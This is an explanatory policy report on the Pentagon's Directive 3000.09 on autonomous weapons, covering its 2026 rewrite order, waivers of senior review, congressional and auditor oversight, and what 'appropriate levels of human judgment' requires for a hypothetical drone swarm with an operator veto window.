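Bajak (2023) reports in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that a Pentagon spokeswoman wouldn't say in November 2023 whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. Bajak found little dispute among scientists, companies and Pentagon officials that the United States would have such weapons within a few years. Experts told him that faster computers and communication between machines would push people into supervisory roles, especially if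 armed forces used drones in swarms. The operator of a veto-window swarm has this kind of role.

The Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for Congress, became more cautious over the same period. Its *Defense Primer* (2022) stated that the United States "does not currently" have lethal autonomous weapons, while its *Defense Primer* (2025) stated that the country "is not known to" have them. The new wording may reflect the Pentagon's silence rather than any evidence of a new weapon.

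By June 2026, the Pentagon was still "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the directive and about specific weapons under review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The same month, a Pentagon official said in the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Taken literally, this means no AI-driven swarm of this kind was in use then, though one could have been in development or waiting for approval.

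The Pentagon has good reasons to keep some of this secret. An enemy could exploit knowing that the launcher swarm had a 20-second window, or which decoys had fooled it in tests. It is harder to see what an enemy would gain from knowing how many weapons the officials had reviewed and how many they had rejected.

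## Who can waive, rewrite or check these rules?

The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review for a weapon that the military urgently needs, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking Congress. President Trump ordered a rewrite in June 2026, but no new version was publicly known by early December. Members of Congress and government auditors can ask questions and demand reports, and Congress can pass laws, but neither Congress nor the auditors approve individual weapons.

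### Has the Pentagon rewritten the directive?

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive.

On 13 August, three weeks before the deadline, the Department of War's public list of its directives, *DoW Directives*, still gave Directive 3000.09 the date 25 January 2023 and showed no amendments. News searches on 4 December, three months after the deadline, found no report of a new version.

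Most likely, the Pentagon was late with the update. It could also have finished the update and kept it off the public site, since the list includes directives that only people with a department certificate can open. Or it could have published the update under a new label. Some entries on the list now begin with "DoWD", for Department of War, instead of "DoDD", so a search for the old name might miss it. But lawmakers and reporters had been waiting for the update since June and would probably have noticed it.

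NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex within the same 90 days. The annex is part of the memorandum, not the directive, but it could contain instructions on autonomous weapons that outsiders can't read.

Nobody can enforce the deadline in court, because the memorandum expressly creates no such right. The 2023 text stays in force until the Pentagon replaces or cancels it. A team seeking approval for the launcher swarm in December 2026 would therefore have to follow the 2023 rules, unless the Pentagon had replaced them without telling the public.

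### What the new version is supposed to do

Trump's memorandum devotes one sentence to the directive and leaves almost everything about the new version open. It calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and requires the update to fit its general policy on AI. It doesn't mention senior review, supervised weapons or appropriate levels of human judgment.

The general policy could support different rewrites. One part directs the military to speed up its use of AI by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a team waiting for six approvals might well call senior review such a barrier. Another part requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable, controllable and rigorously tested, which is much the same as what senior reviewers check.

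The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to "take corrective action as needed". A veto-window swarm fits that definition, but so does a much weaker arrangement, because the correction doesn't have to come before any harm. If the operator watched a drone destroy a crane truck and then recalled the other 23, she would have taken corrective action. The 2023 definition of a supervised weapon is stricter, because the operator must be able to end an attack before unacceptable damage occurs.

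Another sentence could affect what the drones do when they lose contact. It requires the military to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on. The drafters seem to have had vendors and tampering in mind. But a designer who wanted the drones to keep attacking under jamming could cite this requirement, because an enemy with a jammer can disable a swarm that aborts when the link drops.

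Three days after Trump signed the order, the Small Wars Journal staff article *Speed Over Caution* (2026) suggested that the update might relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk autonomy while "retaining human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal systems". The 2023 text has no such requirement, and it already exempts some non-lethal autonomous weapons.

Horowitz wasn't especially worried about the rewrite. He told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that his team had drafted the current version to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons.

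The memorandum also requires a yearly review of the directive. A review needn't produce a new version, but weapons can take several years to develop, so the launcher swarm could get its first three approvals under one version and need the next three under another. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that AI moves so fast that a new policy can be out of date within six months.

### Who can waive senior review?

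Paragraph 4.2 of the 2023 text allows a waiver "in cases of urgent military need". Any of the four officials who conduct the senior reviews may ask for one, and the deputy secretary of defense decides. The Army or a field commander would have to persuade one of the four to ask.

The paragraph does not require the other three to agree. If the under secretary for policy refused to approve the swarm, the vice chairman could ask the deputy secretary to waive the need for that approval.

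A waiver might be most tempting for a change to a weapon already in use. Suppose the Army has fielded the launcher swarm, a war begins, and the commander is losing aircraft. The Army wants the update that cuts the veto window from 20 seconds to five, which probably needs a new senior review. The vice chairman requests a waiver and the deputy secretary signs it that evening. The Army can then field the five-second version without first showing the senior reviewers how often operators still stop a bad attack.

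| Requirement in the 2023 text | After a waiver |
|---|---|
| Three approvals before formal development and three before fielding | Lifted |
| Senior officials' check of the weapon against the review criteria | Lifted |
| New review for a substantially modified version | Lifted |
| A design that allows appropriate levels of human judgment | Remains |
| Realistic testing, including tests of later changes | Remains |
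| Training and certification of operators | Remains |
| Legal review of the weapon | Remains, as a duty of the service that buys it |
| Use in accordance with the law of war and the rules of engagement | Remains |

Breaking Defense wrote that the deputy secretary can waive "most aspects" of the review. The 2023 wording goes slightly further and allows a waiver of everything in the section on senior review, including the officials' check that lawyers have examined the weapon. The service must still conduct a legal review, but only because a separate paragraph requires it. The law of war would bind the operator and her commander even with a waiver.

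Nearly all the standards therefore remain, but the Army no longer has to prove to the senior reviewers that the swarm meets them. The Army would largely be judging its own weapon at a time when it badly wanted to use the swarm. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation would still have to approve test plans for the largest programs and others under that office's oversight, but those might not include two dozen cheap drones.

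The 2023 text also forbids combatant commanders to use a weapon for non-exempt purposes unless it has specific approval under paragraph 1.2.c. A waiver lifts paragraph 1.2.c but doesn't explicitly lift this separate restriction. On a literal reading, the Army could field the five-second swarm under a waiver, but no commander could use it. That can't have been the intent, so a waiver presumably counts as approval, though a careful deputy secretary would state this in the waiver.

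### What counts as an urgent military need?

The directive doesn't define the phrase. The Pentagon has a separate directive on meeting commanders' urgent operational needs quickly, but paragraph 4.2 doesn't refer to it.

A commander losing aircraft to launchers clearly has an urgent need. It is less clear whether a rival's progress in peacetime would count as one. If being slower than China were enough, an offensive swarm could qualify for a waiver at almost any time. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose deputy decides on waivers, has come close to treating a rival's progress as urgent. In a January 2026 speech quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, he called months or years of staff and committee work "unacceptable" and argued that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

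Paragraph 4.2 doesn't require the deputy secretary to give written reasons for a waiver or set an expiry date. NSPM-11 has stricter rules for a different kind of waiver. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its AI policy, but allows exceptions. An exception can last no more than a year, and the head of the agency must report it in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The Pentagon could add both rules to paragraph 4.2 without slowing a wartime decision, because the report comes afterward.

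The deputy secretary could also attach conditions to a waiver, which the directive neither requires nor forbids. He might waive the approvals before formal development but keep those before fielding, or let the Army use the five-second window for 60 days while it gathers evidence.

Nobody outside the Pentagon appears to know whether or how often it has used the waiver. Human Rights Watch reported that an official at a January 2023 briefing wouldn't confirm whether any weapon had gone through review under the 2012 directive, saying he couldn't comment "on individual weapons systems". Refusing to comment on individual systems would also keep any waiver secret.

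### Faster approvals without a waiver

The Pentagon can also speed up the many approvals that Directive 3000.09 does not cover. Hegseth did this for defenses against drones in a memo he signed on 28 September 2026, which ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarized.

Under the memo, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. When tests suggest low or manageable risk, officials must give interim approval so that troops can use the weapon while the longer paperwork continues. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. If a request goes unanswered for 30 days, the person who made it must notify the secretary's office.

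These rules apply only to systems for stopping drones. Many such systems are already exempt from senior review because they defend crewed bases or ships under an operator's supervision. The memo does not apply to the launcher swarm. It also would not apply to a base's interceptor drones if a commander wanted to send them to hunt launchers, even if the Army had quickly cleared them for defense.

Under the 2023 text, the team must persuade three officials that the swarm is ready, and it can't proceed if they don't answer. If Hegseth extended the counter-drone memo's approach to offensive weapons, officials would have to explain a refusal in writing and could get into trouble for taking too long. Under the memo, commanders must also weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. That makes good sense at a base with drones flying toward it, but less sense in a launcher hunt,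 where the commander may lose a target by waiting but may kill a truck driver by attacking too early.

### Is a human always in the loop?

The Pentagon approved its revised joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a new chapter on the future of targeting includes a passage in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision".

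Both could be accurate, because the chapter describes the future and the official described the present. But the official's answer left open whether a human would stay in the loop once the military adopted the systems in the chapter. A Joint Staff spokesperson called the changes to the doctrine "significant" and said they came from a multiyear process.

The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" for decisions made with AI, but Bloomberg found that it didn't supply them. The public can't check the wording because the most recent openly available edition dates from 2018.

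A planner couldn't use the new chapter to avoid senior review, because the 2023 directive requires the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to write joint doctrine that complies with it. If a plan calls for a swarm that hunts launchers while a person monitors it, the swarm still needs approval.

In another statement that June, an official went further, telling NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The 2023 text contains no such rule, and Colonel Marc Pelini made much the same mistake in 2021. The official may only have meant that a person always switches the weapon on and is responsible for its use. That would be correct, but it would also be true of a swarm whose operator had no veto.

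### A senator's six questions

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump ordered the rewrite. Gallego (2026) worried that a hurried update could shorten testing, speed up fielding, or make it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgment. He asked for answers by 26 June to six sets of questions:

- How will the new directive prevent autonomous weapons, or targeting advice from AI, from causing attacks on American troops?
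- Has the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries want to use accidents with autonomous weapons to cost the United States its bases and overflight rights in allied countries?
- How is it balancing speed against the risk that an enemy will manipulate these weapons into hitting friendly troops or civilians?
- What protects civilians in countries that host American forces?
- Has the Pentagon told allies about autonomous weapons that it has fielded in their territory or is moving through it, and how often?
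- Who is working on reducing harm to civilians, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group have its own staff for this?

A veto might not solve the problem in the third question. Suppose an allied army uses the same model of launcher as the enemy, and the enemy jams the signals the drones use to find their position. A drone strays over the border and finds an allied launcher. The software classifies the launcher correctly, and the operator sees a clear picture of the type of vehicle she is looking for. She has no reason to veto the attack unless her screen also shows that the drone's position is unreliable or that allied launchers are nearby.

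Gallego asked mostly about consequences. He didn't ask how many senior reviews the Pentagon had held, whether it had granted waivers, or whether the new version would change the exemptions for supervised weapons. Answers to these three questions would show more directly how easily an offensive swarm could reach the battlefield.

Gallego sent copies of the letter to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and Lieutenant General Stephen Marks, the director of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Michael's post makes him one of the three officials who approve a weapon before formal development and one of the four who can request a waiver. The week after the letter, NOTUS reported that Gallego had not yet heard from Hegseth's office, though the deadline for a reply had not passed.

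### What Congress can demand

Congress has used recent defense authorization acts, the yearly laws that set policy for the Pentagon, to require reports on changes to the directive, approvals of autonomous weapons, and waivers. These requirements don't give lawmakers a vote, so the deputy secretary could waive the review of the five-second swarm even if lawmakers objected. The public might not learn about the waiver if the report stayed secret.

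Lawmakers who know about a waiver can question officials, hold hearings or cut the program's funding. A deputy secretary who expects to explain a waiver to them also has a reason to grant waivers sparingly.

In 2026 the Senate was considering stronger measures. According to NOTUS, its version of the next authorization act would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also turn some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests. The bill hadn't reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described it in June.

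A law like this would limit later rewrites, because the Pentagon can delete the phrase about human judgment from its own directive but not from a statute. Congress could also learn from the incident reports that a veto had failed, for example if a swarm destroyed a crane truck because the operator missed a countdown. The directive currently requires the military to monitor its weapons for problems but not to share what it finds with anyone outside.

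The bill doesn't explain what human judgment requires, so the Pentagon would probably still decide that itself in most cases. Horowitz told NOTUS that a law securing the human's central role in decisions to use force was "a great example of a place where Congress could make a difference".

### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on the Pentagon's AI projects on 14 October 2026. The report examined whether teams followed six principles for responsible AI, including testing and real-time monitoring, from a 2021 Pentagon memo. It didn't examine senior reviews under Directive 3000.09.

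The auditors surveyed 10 officials, each involved in a different project. The projects included tools that identify targets automatically and others that process surveillance. According to an NPR report carried by KJZZ, six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations. Four said the requirements for their projects weren't in line with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the projects once the military was using them.

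The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, so 10 answers are too few to show how common these problems are. Some of the 10 projects were also at an early stage, when a team may reasonably not have decided how to monitor the finished system. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the principles come from a memo and aren't binding rules.

The answers on monitoring would matter more if any of those three projects was a weapon, because the 2023 directive requires monitoring for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. If a team building a launcher swarm didn't know whether anyone would monitor it, the team wouldn't be ready for the second review. A waiver would let the team field the swarm without any of those officials asking about monitoring.

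The auditors also found that the division that helps teach Pentagon staff about responsible AI had permission to hire 10 people in 2023, but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. The directive requires AI weapons to follow the department's responsible AI strategy, so a swarm's developers might need advice from this division.

The Government Accountability Office recommended that the Pentagon fill the staffing gap and set out more clearly what the office overseeing AI rules must do. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October, only eight days after the report appeared. Auditors can check again, but they can't stop the Pentagon from fielding a weapon or order it to hire anyone.

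### Would the new command approve its own swarms?

Hegseth wants the planned Autonomous Warfare Command to have powers similar to those of a military service, which could include buying its own weapons. None of the published accounts describes it as having authority over approvals or waivers under Directive 3000.09.

Much about the command was still unsettled in December 2026. The 30 November memo that Vincent obtained told officials to discuss the command's powers with Congress by 31 December and to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. Under the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't act.

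Sources disagree about whether creating the command requires an act of Congress. Vincent reported that it does. But National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* cites a law that lets the president set up a combatant command himself and notify Congress within 60 days, and gives the example of Space Command, which Trump re-established in 2019. That account is more convincing because it identifies the law. The Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and the command might need legislation to control its own budget and purchases.

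The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would create a similar command with its own budget and authority to run operational tests, but Congress may not approve it. The House had not adopted the idea, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in December that support for the new command was uncertain.

If the Pentagon set up the command under the 2023 text, the command would have to obey the directive but couldn't submit the launcher swarm for review itself. The organizations that can submit systems include the military departments, the defense agencies and only one combatant command, Special Operations Command. The new command would have to persuade one of these organizations to apply, or the Pentagon would have to add the new command to the directive.

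Adding it to the list would be a modest change, since the three officials would still decide. The secretary could go much further and let the commander approve autonomous weapons or grant waivers. The 2023 directive assigns those decisions to others, but the Pentagon can rewrite it. If Congress also let the command run its own operational tests, a single headquarters could request a swarm, test it, judge the results and send it into combat, though no published document proposes this.

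On 1 October 2026, the Army's acting secretary ordered faster fielding of several kinds of autonomous equipment by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review. The equipment includes combat vehicles and "autonomous fires", a term that would normally cover weapons such as artillery and missiles. Any offensive weapon among them that chooses its own targets for lethal attack would need all six approvals, or a waiver, by the 2028 deadline.

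## What does "appropriate levels of human judgment" require?

The 2023 version of the directive requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define that phrase, set a minimum time for a decision, limit how many drones one operator may supervise, or require anyone to approve each attack.

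The rules around the phrase imply that, at a minimum, someone has to decide where and for how long a weapon may attack, and the people using it have to understand what it will do. The US government thinks a commander can often meet the standard by making these decisions before launch. Campaigners for "meaningful human control" think a person has to judge each target in its circumstances.

### What the text leaves open

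The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" appears five times in the directive, in rules on design, training and senior review. The Department of Defense glossary has no entry for it. The wording hasn't changed since 2012. Scharre wrote in his 2023 commentary that changing it would have been "very significant" because it was a centerpiece of the American position in talks at the United Nations.

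The rule requires weapons to be designed to "allow" people to exercise judgment. If an operator has a minute to study each picture but approves them all without looking, her conduct doesn't show that the weapon breaks this rule. She has probably broken a separate rule that requires people who operate these weapons to use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war.

The rule also names commanders and operators together without dividing the decisions between them, so a commander could exercise nearly all the judgment for one weapon and an operator could do so for another.

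"Over the use of force" could refer to each strike or only to the mission as a whole. It can't create a general duty to approve every strike, because the standard also covers autonomous weapons, which can attack without further human intervention. If it did, no weapon could meet the standard while operating autonomously, and the three officials would have nothing to review. The phrase could still require approval of each strike by particular weapons in particular places.

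The lack of numbers matters most when one person supervises many drones. If an operator needs 10 seconds to judge a picture, she can handle six a minute. A swarm of 30 drones that each report a target every two minutes would send her 15 a minute. No rule on staffing forbids this, so an official who objected would have to argue from the general standards that she had too little time.

### What the surrounding rules imply

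Because a weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area that people intend, the commander has to have some limits in mind. Launching a weapon to roam until it finds something doesn't count as exercising judgment over whatever it hits.

Because a weapon that can't keep within those limits must stop or get new input, a decision made before launch also no longer holds if the weapon leaves the situation the commander had in mind. In 2018, American diplomats noted that even an attack on an authorized target could be "unintended" if the two sides agreed to a ceasefire after the authorization. There is much more time for that to happen during a drone's three-hour search than in the minutes before a torpedo hits, so someone has to be able to send the drone new instructions.

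The directive requires understandable controls and displays so that operators can make "informed and appropriate decisions regarding the engagement of targets". This rule doesn't show that a person must decide after the weapon has found a target, because it also covers missiles whose crews make every decision before launch, though supporters of a strict reading could argue that it means informed decisions about each target.

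The required training has to teach commanders as well as operators what the weapon's software can and can't do. A commander who wrongly believes the software can tell a launcher from a crane truck can't properly judge the risk to civilians.

Together, these rules exclude a weapon that searches without limits, or one that its users can't understand or switch off, but they don't define "appropriate levels of human judgment". In senior review, officials check human judgment separately from limits, training and displays. The separate check would be pointless if passing the others guaranteed enough human judgment. The phrase must require something more, which the directive doesn't explain.

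Human Rights Watch complained that neither version of the directive made clear what an appropriate level was or who would determine it. The complaint about who decides is only partly right, because three officials decide for weapons that need senior review, and the service that develops an exempt weapon is responsible for designing it to the same standard. But the directive gives neither the officials nor the service a test to apply, and outsiders can't see what either has accepted.

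### The official reading

The fullest official explanation is *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, a working paper the United States submitted to international talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in August 2018. Four months earlier, some delegations had urged that the talks focus on "human control". The paper explains the 2012 directive, but the Pentagon kept the phrase word for word in 2023, so the explanation still applies.

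The diplomats wrote that "appropriate" is flexible because no single level of judgment suits every situation. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon. Sometimes less human involvement is better. For example, the Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot systems can hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. The diplomats expected such cases to become more common as the technology improved.

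The United States also distinguished judgment from control. An operator who controls every part of a weapon but approves by reflex every strike it recommends exercises "little, if any, judgment". Automating basic tasks can improve judgment by giving the operator more time to think about the wider situation.

Taking control away from a person sometimes serves his intentions better. The paper's example is an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and hands control back to the pilot once the danger has passed. This is an easy case because a pilot almost never wants to hit the ground, whereas a commander may have no settled intention about a truck he has never seen.

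The diplomats described two ways people can exercise judgment over targets they haven't seen. They can confine the weapon to an area that is a military target, such as an enemy headquarters complex, much as artillery crews fire at an area. They can also program the weapon to attack only a signal that civilian objects generally don't produce, such as the emissions of an enemy radar. In both cases, people choose beforehand the conditions in which a target should be lawful, so the weapon doesn't have to make that judgment.

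The later *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists a use of autonomy that closely matches a searching swarm. A weapon could select and attack specific targets that the commander or operator "did not know of" when activating it. On the official US reading, human judgment therefore doesn't always require a person to know which objects the weapon will hit.

The Congressional Research Service gives a shorter version in its primer on American policy, updated in March 2026. It explains that the standard requires broader human involvement in decisions about "how, when, where, and why" people will use the weapon, rather than the manual control that "is often reported". For a swarm, a commander might decide to send armed drones (how) over a certain valley (where) before noon (when) to protect his aircraft (why), but the list doesn't include choosing which vehicle to hit.

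Those four words are the service's own summary and don't appear in the directive. The service works for Congress, so its primer doesn't bind the Pentagon, but the primer is consistent with the 2018 paper and quotes it.

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is deliberately vague. Just Security cites a 2016 US statement that the right level varies with the weapon's operating environment. It adds that the level also depends on what the weapon does, how much time people have, and how the weapon might fail.

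Pentagon officials sometimes describe a stricter practice. In June 2026, Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, announced a network of AI programs that give commanders information and promised to keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision", according to the Bloomberg report that NDTV carried. He wasn't interpreting the directive. If the directive did require this of every weapon, a commander's general decision to launch a swarm would hardly be enough.

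### The case for judging each target

The position of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots appears in two documents for the April 2018 round of the Geneva talks. *Human Interaction and Control of Weapons Systems* (2018), a flyer, advertised a briefing with Scharre as a guest speaker that would discuss how to keep human control over "individual attacks in all circumstances". In its advice to governments, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) linked meaningful human control to the "critical functions" of identifying targets, selecting them and applying force.

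Human Rights Watch wants a treaty banning weapons that by their nature select and attack targets without meaningful human control, and all autonomous weapons that target people. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons only if people kept meaningful control over them. By 2023, more than 70 countries had said a new treaty was necessary, but the United States opposed negotiating one.

The strongest reason for judging each target is that a commander can't take account of facts that don't exist yet. Suppose he sends drones to hunt for a launcher at ten o'clock, when it is parked in an empty field. By noon, its crew has driven it to a street beside a clinic. The launcher is still a military target, but an attack might now kill patients. The law of war requires the attacker to weigh expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and that balance may have changed since the drones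 were sent.

The United States accepts that a commander must make this legal judgment and that the machine doesn't have to. So unless someone looks at the street before the drone dives, nobody weighs the risk to the clinic.

An American official could reply that the commander should have considered such risks at ten o'clock. He could have chosen an area with no clinics, sent the drones for 10 minutes instead of two hours, or given them smaller warheads. This is a good answer for an empty desert or a closed enemy base, but a weaker one for a town, where the commander would have to foresee where trucks and civilians might be throughout the mission.

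The two sides also disagree about responsibility. American diplomats wrote in 2018 that machines are not "intervening moral agents", so people remain responsible for using a weapon however autonomous it is. Critics worry that this leaves someone to blame without giving that person a real chance to prevent the harm. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Military Times, September 2026) reported testimony on this point to Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission.

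Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that an approval button "alone does not demonstrate the control". She said that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. She also doubted that someone supervising several systems could spot a mistake and step in before it did harm.

Though they use different terms, Mysyshyn and the American diplomats both think that a person can approve a strike without judging it. The diplomats concluded that control was the wrong thing to measure, while Mysyshyn's complaint points toward giving the person more time and better information. A rule that required approval for every target but let the operator approve 15 a minute would satisfy neither of them.

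Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, suggested to the same commission that policymakers ask not only how autonomous a system is, but also whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterward. The 2023 directive partly covers these questions by calling for technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. An audit can help explain why a drone hit the wrong truck, but it can't prevent the strike.

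### Is the standard flexible, or impossible to fail?

The best argument for leaving the phrase undefined is that any single minimum time for human judgment would be wrong for some weapons. If every attack required 20 seconds of human thought, a ship couldn't defend itself, because a missile flying at the speed of sound covers nearly 7 km in that time. A minimum short enough for the ship, such as half a second, would do nothing to restrain a drone hunting for trucks.

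The United States added that technology would soon make fixed international standards obsolete, because a weapon that would endanger civilians if built today might, with future technology, be more accurate than the alternatives. It also argued that control shouldn't be "an end in itself", since what matters is using weapons lawfully and protecting civilians.

Critics can reply that a flexible standard could still set minimum requirements for particular kinds of weapon. The directive already treats a gun that intercepts missiles differently from a drone that hunts for targets, so it could also set different rules for how people supervise them. Advocates of human control don't have to demand the same amount everywhere, either. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) outlines several levels of control, based on research into how people supervise machines. The worry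 about obsolete rules is also more serious for a treaty than for an internal directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite whenever it likes.

The critics' best argument is that no weapon could clearly fail the standard. Somebody always decides to use a weapon. If that decision can count as enough judgment, and the Pentagon decides privately when it does, an outsider can't show that a design breaks the rule. A swarm that gave its operator one second to look at each target could pass if officials decided that the commander had exercised enough judgment.

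Supporters of the directive can name weapons that should fail its human judgment requirement, including one that searches for targets without limits on time or area and one whose operators can't predict what it will do next. But those weapons would break other, more specific rules in the directive. The diplomats' example of the reflexive button-presser suggests that they wouldn't count every human action as judgment. They didn't claim, however, that a weapon with a reflexive operator would break the requirement, because very little judgment after activation may be appropriate for some weapons.

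The critics exaggerate if they mean that the whole directive excludes nothing, but they are close to right about the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Officials can cite it as a reason to reject a weapon, but it rarely requires them to. To set a limit on drones per operator or a minimum time to look at a target, the Pentagon would have to write it into the directive, into guidance, or into the approval of a particular weapon.

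"Meaningful human control" has a similar weakness. Just Security calls it equally ambiguous, and American diplomats complained in 2018 that people interpreted "human control" in different ways. One official might call a three-second glance meaningful, while another might want a minute and a second camera angle. Campaigners have specified that people must control decisions about individual attacks, but their standard is less clear about how much a person must do.

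### A torpedo, a ship's gun and a searching swarm

Three weapons that all steer or aim themselves show how the appropriate level might vary.

| | Torpedo fired at one warship | Ship's gun in automatic mode | Swarm hunting one type of vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people know when they activate it | Which ship they want to hit | That missiles may attack the ship | The type of target and the search area |
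| How long it then works by itself | Minutes | Seconds per missile, though the mode may stay on longer | Possibly hours |
| A likely mistake | Hitting another ship nearby | Hitting a friendly aircraft | Hitting a civilian vehicle |
| When human judgment helps most | Before firing | When switching to automatic mode | When planning the search, and again when a drone finds something |

A submarine crew identifies an enemy warship 10 km away and fires a torpedo that homes on the noise of the ship's propellers. At 75 km per hour, the torpedo takes eight minutes to arrive. Nobody needs to approve its final turn toward the ship, because the crew has already chosen that ship.

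The crew must still consider what else the torpedo might detect. A ferry traveling at 28 km per hour moves almost 4 km in eight minutes, so one that was a safe distance away at launch could end up near the target. Appropriate judgment would include checking the surrounding traffic and limiting where the torpedo may search. That would probably satisfy both sides of the debate, since the crew would be judging one particular ship and the conditions around it. Firing the torpedo into a bay where some enemy ship might be hiding would be more like using the searching swarm.

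The crew has no time to judge each missile, so the captain's main decision is when to switch the ship's gun to automatic mode. If friendly helicopters are about to land, he may need to keep it off or restrict where it can fire.

Human judgment can fail here too. The United States cited studies of Patriot systems that accidentally shot down friendly aircraft, and concluded that operator error often causes such failures and that better training could prevent some of them. A supporter of stricter control might conclude that people are poor supervisors of fast machines. Under either conclusion, the crew would need to practice deciding when to leave automatic mode off.

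The commander of a searching swarm knows less than the submarine crew, because he hasn't identified a particular target, and he usually has more time than the captain, because no missile is flying at him. Each difference is a reason to expect more human judgment after launch. On the official reading, he could make up for some of what he doesn't know by choosing the conditions for attack carefully. For example, he could limit the drones to active military radars inside a closed enemy base. This uses both methods the diplomats described, so he can be fairly sure in advance that whatever the drones hit will be a military target.

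Drones that look for trucks on public roads can't rely on the area being a military target or on military trucks looking different from civilian ones. The American paper also mentions artillery shells that sense a category of target and guide themselves to it, but a shell searches a small patch of ground for a short time. A swarm that hunts over a town for hours may come across hundreds of vehicles that its commander didn't know about.

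He could shorten the mission, shrink the area, or have a person examine each vehicle before a drone attacks it. The 2023 text doesn't specify how much of this he must do. But if "appropriate" depends on the circumstances, as the US government says, the text should require much more of him over the town than over the enemy base.

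## Would a veto window over an offensive swarm meet that standard?

A swarm with a veto window could meet the standard over an empty desert, where the commander can decide almost everything important before launch. It probably wouldn't over a town if one operator had 20 seconds to check several trucks at once, because having a veto matters less than what she can find out before it expires.

### Stopping an attack and judging it

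A swarm can count as operator-supervised and still fail the general standard, or the reverse. It counts as operator-supervised only if its operator can end an attack before the attack does unacceptable damage. It meets the general standard only if the whole scheme, from the commander's plan to the drone's dive, allows appropriate levels of human judgment.

The launcher swarm could fail the test for supervision and still be approved. It needs senior review whether or not the veto works, and the officials' checklist doesn't require an operator to be able to stop each attack. If the officials found enough human judgment in the commander's plan, they could approve the swarm as an unsupervised autonomous weapon. Failing the test would matter more for the escorts in the radar-station example, because only supervised weapons can skip review when they defend other drones.

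Suppose each drone sends the operator the word "launcher" and a map position, but no picture. The swarm is arguably supervised, because she can stop any attack in time. But her veto adds almost no judgment, because she can't tell which attacks to stop.

The directive doesn't define unacceptable damage. The Department of Defense's nearest guidance is its definition of an unintended engagement, which refers to collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The Pentagon accepts the risk of a first mistaken shot from a ship's automatic gun because the ship might otherwise sink. That risk is harder to accept for the launcher swarm because its first mistake could kill a truck driver even though nothing forced the commander to attack within 20 seconds. A fair test for the swarm is therefore whether the operator can stop the first wrong attack.

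### How many attacks can one operator check?

The operator must notice an announcement, judge the target and send the veto early enough for the drone to turn away before the point of no return, the last moment at which it can still break off.

Suppose six drones announce targets at the same moment, each with a 20-second veto window. The radio signals and the drone's turn take three of those seconds, which leaves the operator 17. She needs eight seconds to notice a picture, study it and decide, so she has time for only two pictures. The other four drones attack targets she hasn't examined.

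The number of targets she can check is the time left in the veto window after the fixed delays, divided by the time she needs for each picture and rounded down. To check all six at eight seconds each, with three seconds of fixed delays, she would need a 51-second window.

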